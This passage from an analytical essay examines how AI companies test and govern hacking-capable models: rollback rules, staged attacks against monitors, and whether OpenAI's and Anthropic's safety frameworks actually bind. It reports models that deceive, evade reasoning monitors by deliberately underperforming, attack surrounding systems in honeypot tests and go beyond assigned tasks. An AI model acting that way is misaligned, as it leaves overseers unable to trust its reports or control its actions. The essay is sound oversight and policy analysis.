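| Roll back | Any of these: a real attacker gets past the safeguards; the company can't repair a serious jailbreak within hours; the monitor stops working | The safety lead on duty, at once; restoring access requires the same approval as widening it |

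Access is widened only when all the conditions for doing so are met, but any single warning is enough to restrict it, because an unnecessary restriction costs far less than a successful attack. If suspending the model for a day costs $20 million and a successful attack would cost $50 billion, a suspension is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.04 percent chance of preventing an attack. Someone who has to reach the chief executive at night before suspending the model may act too late to prevent one.

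The numbers in the table are less reassuring than they look. By the 3/n rule, a monitor that catches all 30 staged attacks could still miss about one in ten. Staged attacks may also be easier to catch than real ones, so the company should have outsiders design some of the staged attacks and keep the details from the people who run the monitor.

A rollback stops new use of the model, but attackers keep the tools they have already made, and defenders lose the model just when they may need it. The company might therefore withdraw the hacking abilities from most users and leave vetted defenders with access, unless one of the defenders was the source of the problem. It should also warn the owners of the affected software. Nobody can roll back published weights, so a successful hosted trial isn't a sufficient reason to publish them.

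OpenAI followed part of this pattern when it reserved Astra's strongest hacking features for a small group of testers. The rollout of the rest of the model was faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on September 3 that selected organizations would get it first and paying customers would get it "in the coming days", which is too little time to learn much about misuse.

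OpenAI also made the decision itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. In the example above, the outside reviewer can block a wider release, which most reviewers cannot do today. A public regulator with the same power would be better, because the people who might lose their hospital have no say in which reviewer the company hires.

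### Quiet periods

Suppose the 30 organizations use the model for three months and nobody detects an attack. The safeguards may be good, or the model may not be capable enough to do serious damage. Attacks may also be under way that the company hasn't noticed.

Suppose the company begins by giving each of these explanations a one-third chance. A quiet three months has a 95 percent chance of happening if the safeguards are good or the model is weak. It might still have an 80 percent chance if detection is poor, since the company would probably miss whatever happened. After the quiet period, the chance that detection is poor is

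0.80 / (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.30

Three months without an alert have reduced the chance that detection is poor only from 33 to 30 percent. If the company stages three attacks and its monitor catches them all, that chance falls below 1 percent, assuming a good monitor catches 90 percent of such attacks and a poor one 20 percent. The company can therefore learn more from an afternoon of testing than from months of waiting, if the staged attacks are realistic.

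Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models is an example of poor detection because it missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the missed incident only because it was gathering records to share with METR, an outside organization.

Detection can also get worse as models improve. In OpenAI's "honeypot" tests, which tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes while it thinks, and it sometimes evaded monitoring in tests of whether it could, such as by deliberately underperforming. A clean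 record for Astra is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the same record would be for Sol.

If AI hasn't caused a catastrophe because models aren't capable enough, that record will become less reassuring as they improve. In their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. If they are right, the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't much evidence that Anthropic's safeguards will contain a stronger model.

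### Whether company frameworks bind

All this depends on companies following their own rules when that is expensive. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

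OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can do less good once a similar model is available without them. This is partly fair, since a criminal will use the other model instead. But OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold, and its promise to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor sets a low standard if the competitor's are very poor. Even without this clause, the framework calls for the Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

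Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework does not guarantee any safety measures. They classified its provisions by how strongly they constrain people, and found that it "requests" certain evaluations but "demands" none. This finding is partly due to their method. They count a provision as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and a company policy could hardly meet that standard. They also say that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, because it no longer uses that label. This claim is overstated, because any threshold leaves some capabilities below it.

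Coggins and colleagues make a stronger point about who decides. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice and can act without consulting it. The board can reverse a decision, but its approval isn't required beforehand. Coggins and colleagues weaken their argument by saying that Sam Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, which he had left in September 2024. A framework like this can inform a chief executive who wants to be careful, but it can't do much to prevent careless decisions.

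Astra tested the framework's strictest rule. For a model at the Critical level, the 2025 version required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra, continued smaller experiments under stricter controls and wrote new security standards as it went. It could argue that it followed the rule, since it hadn't yet confirmed the Critical level and it was specifying the safeguards. But a rule is fairly loose if a company can satisfy it by writing its own standard during the emergency. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* considered the real test to be whether the framework would hold under commercial pressure.

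In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a stricter commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In its revised policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to slow Astra, which Axios thought might be the first time a leading company had held back its own model over hacking risks.

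Anthropic's argument could be right, since the other companies may set the pace and the standards if the most careful one stops. But every company can think of itself as the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will ever pause. OpenAI's two-week pause in August also suggests that a short pause is feasible, though it is weak evidence about a year-long one.

Anthropic gave another reason that month for not pausing as OpenAI had. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. This is hard to reconcile with METR's October view that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

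METR also had little power over Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. To its credit, it did neither, and METR expected different terms in future. But a company's main check can't be an outsider it can silence, and METR had no authority to delay a model whatever it found. Anthropic can also change its own thresholds, and its August report lists changes to two of them, for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies should correct badly chosen thresholds, but a threshold constrains a company less when the company can change it than when somebody else controls it.

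The best evidence that a company's own rules can constrain it came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back. The company said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so OpenAI gave up something valuable.

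OpenAI decided not to release the model because of precursors, before any customer had used it. But the decision was easier because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a strong product to sell. A company that was behind its competitors and short of money would have had more reason to release the model anyway.

California's SB 53 now makes these frameworks somewhat more binding. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with what a company might lose by delaying a leading model for even a week.
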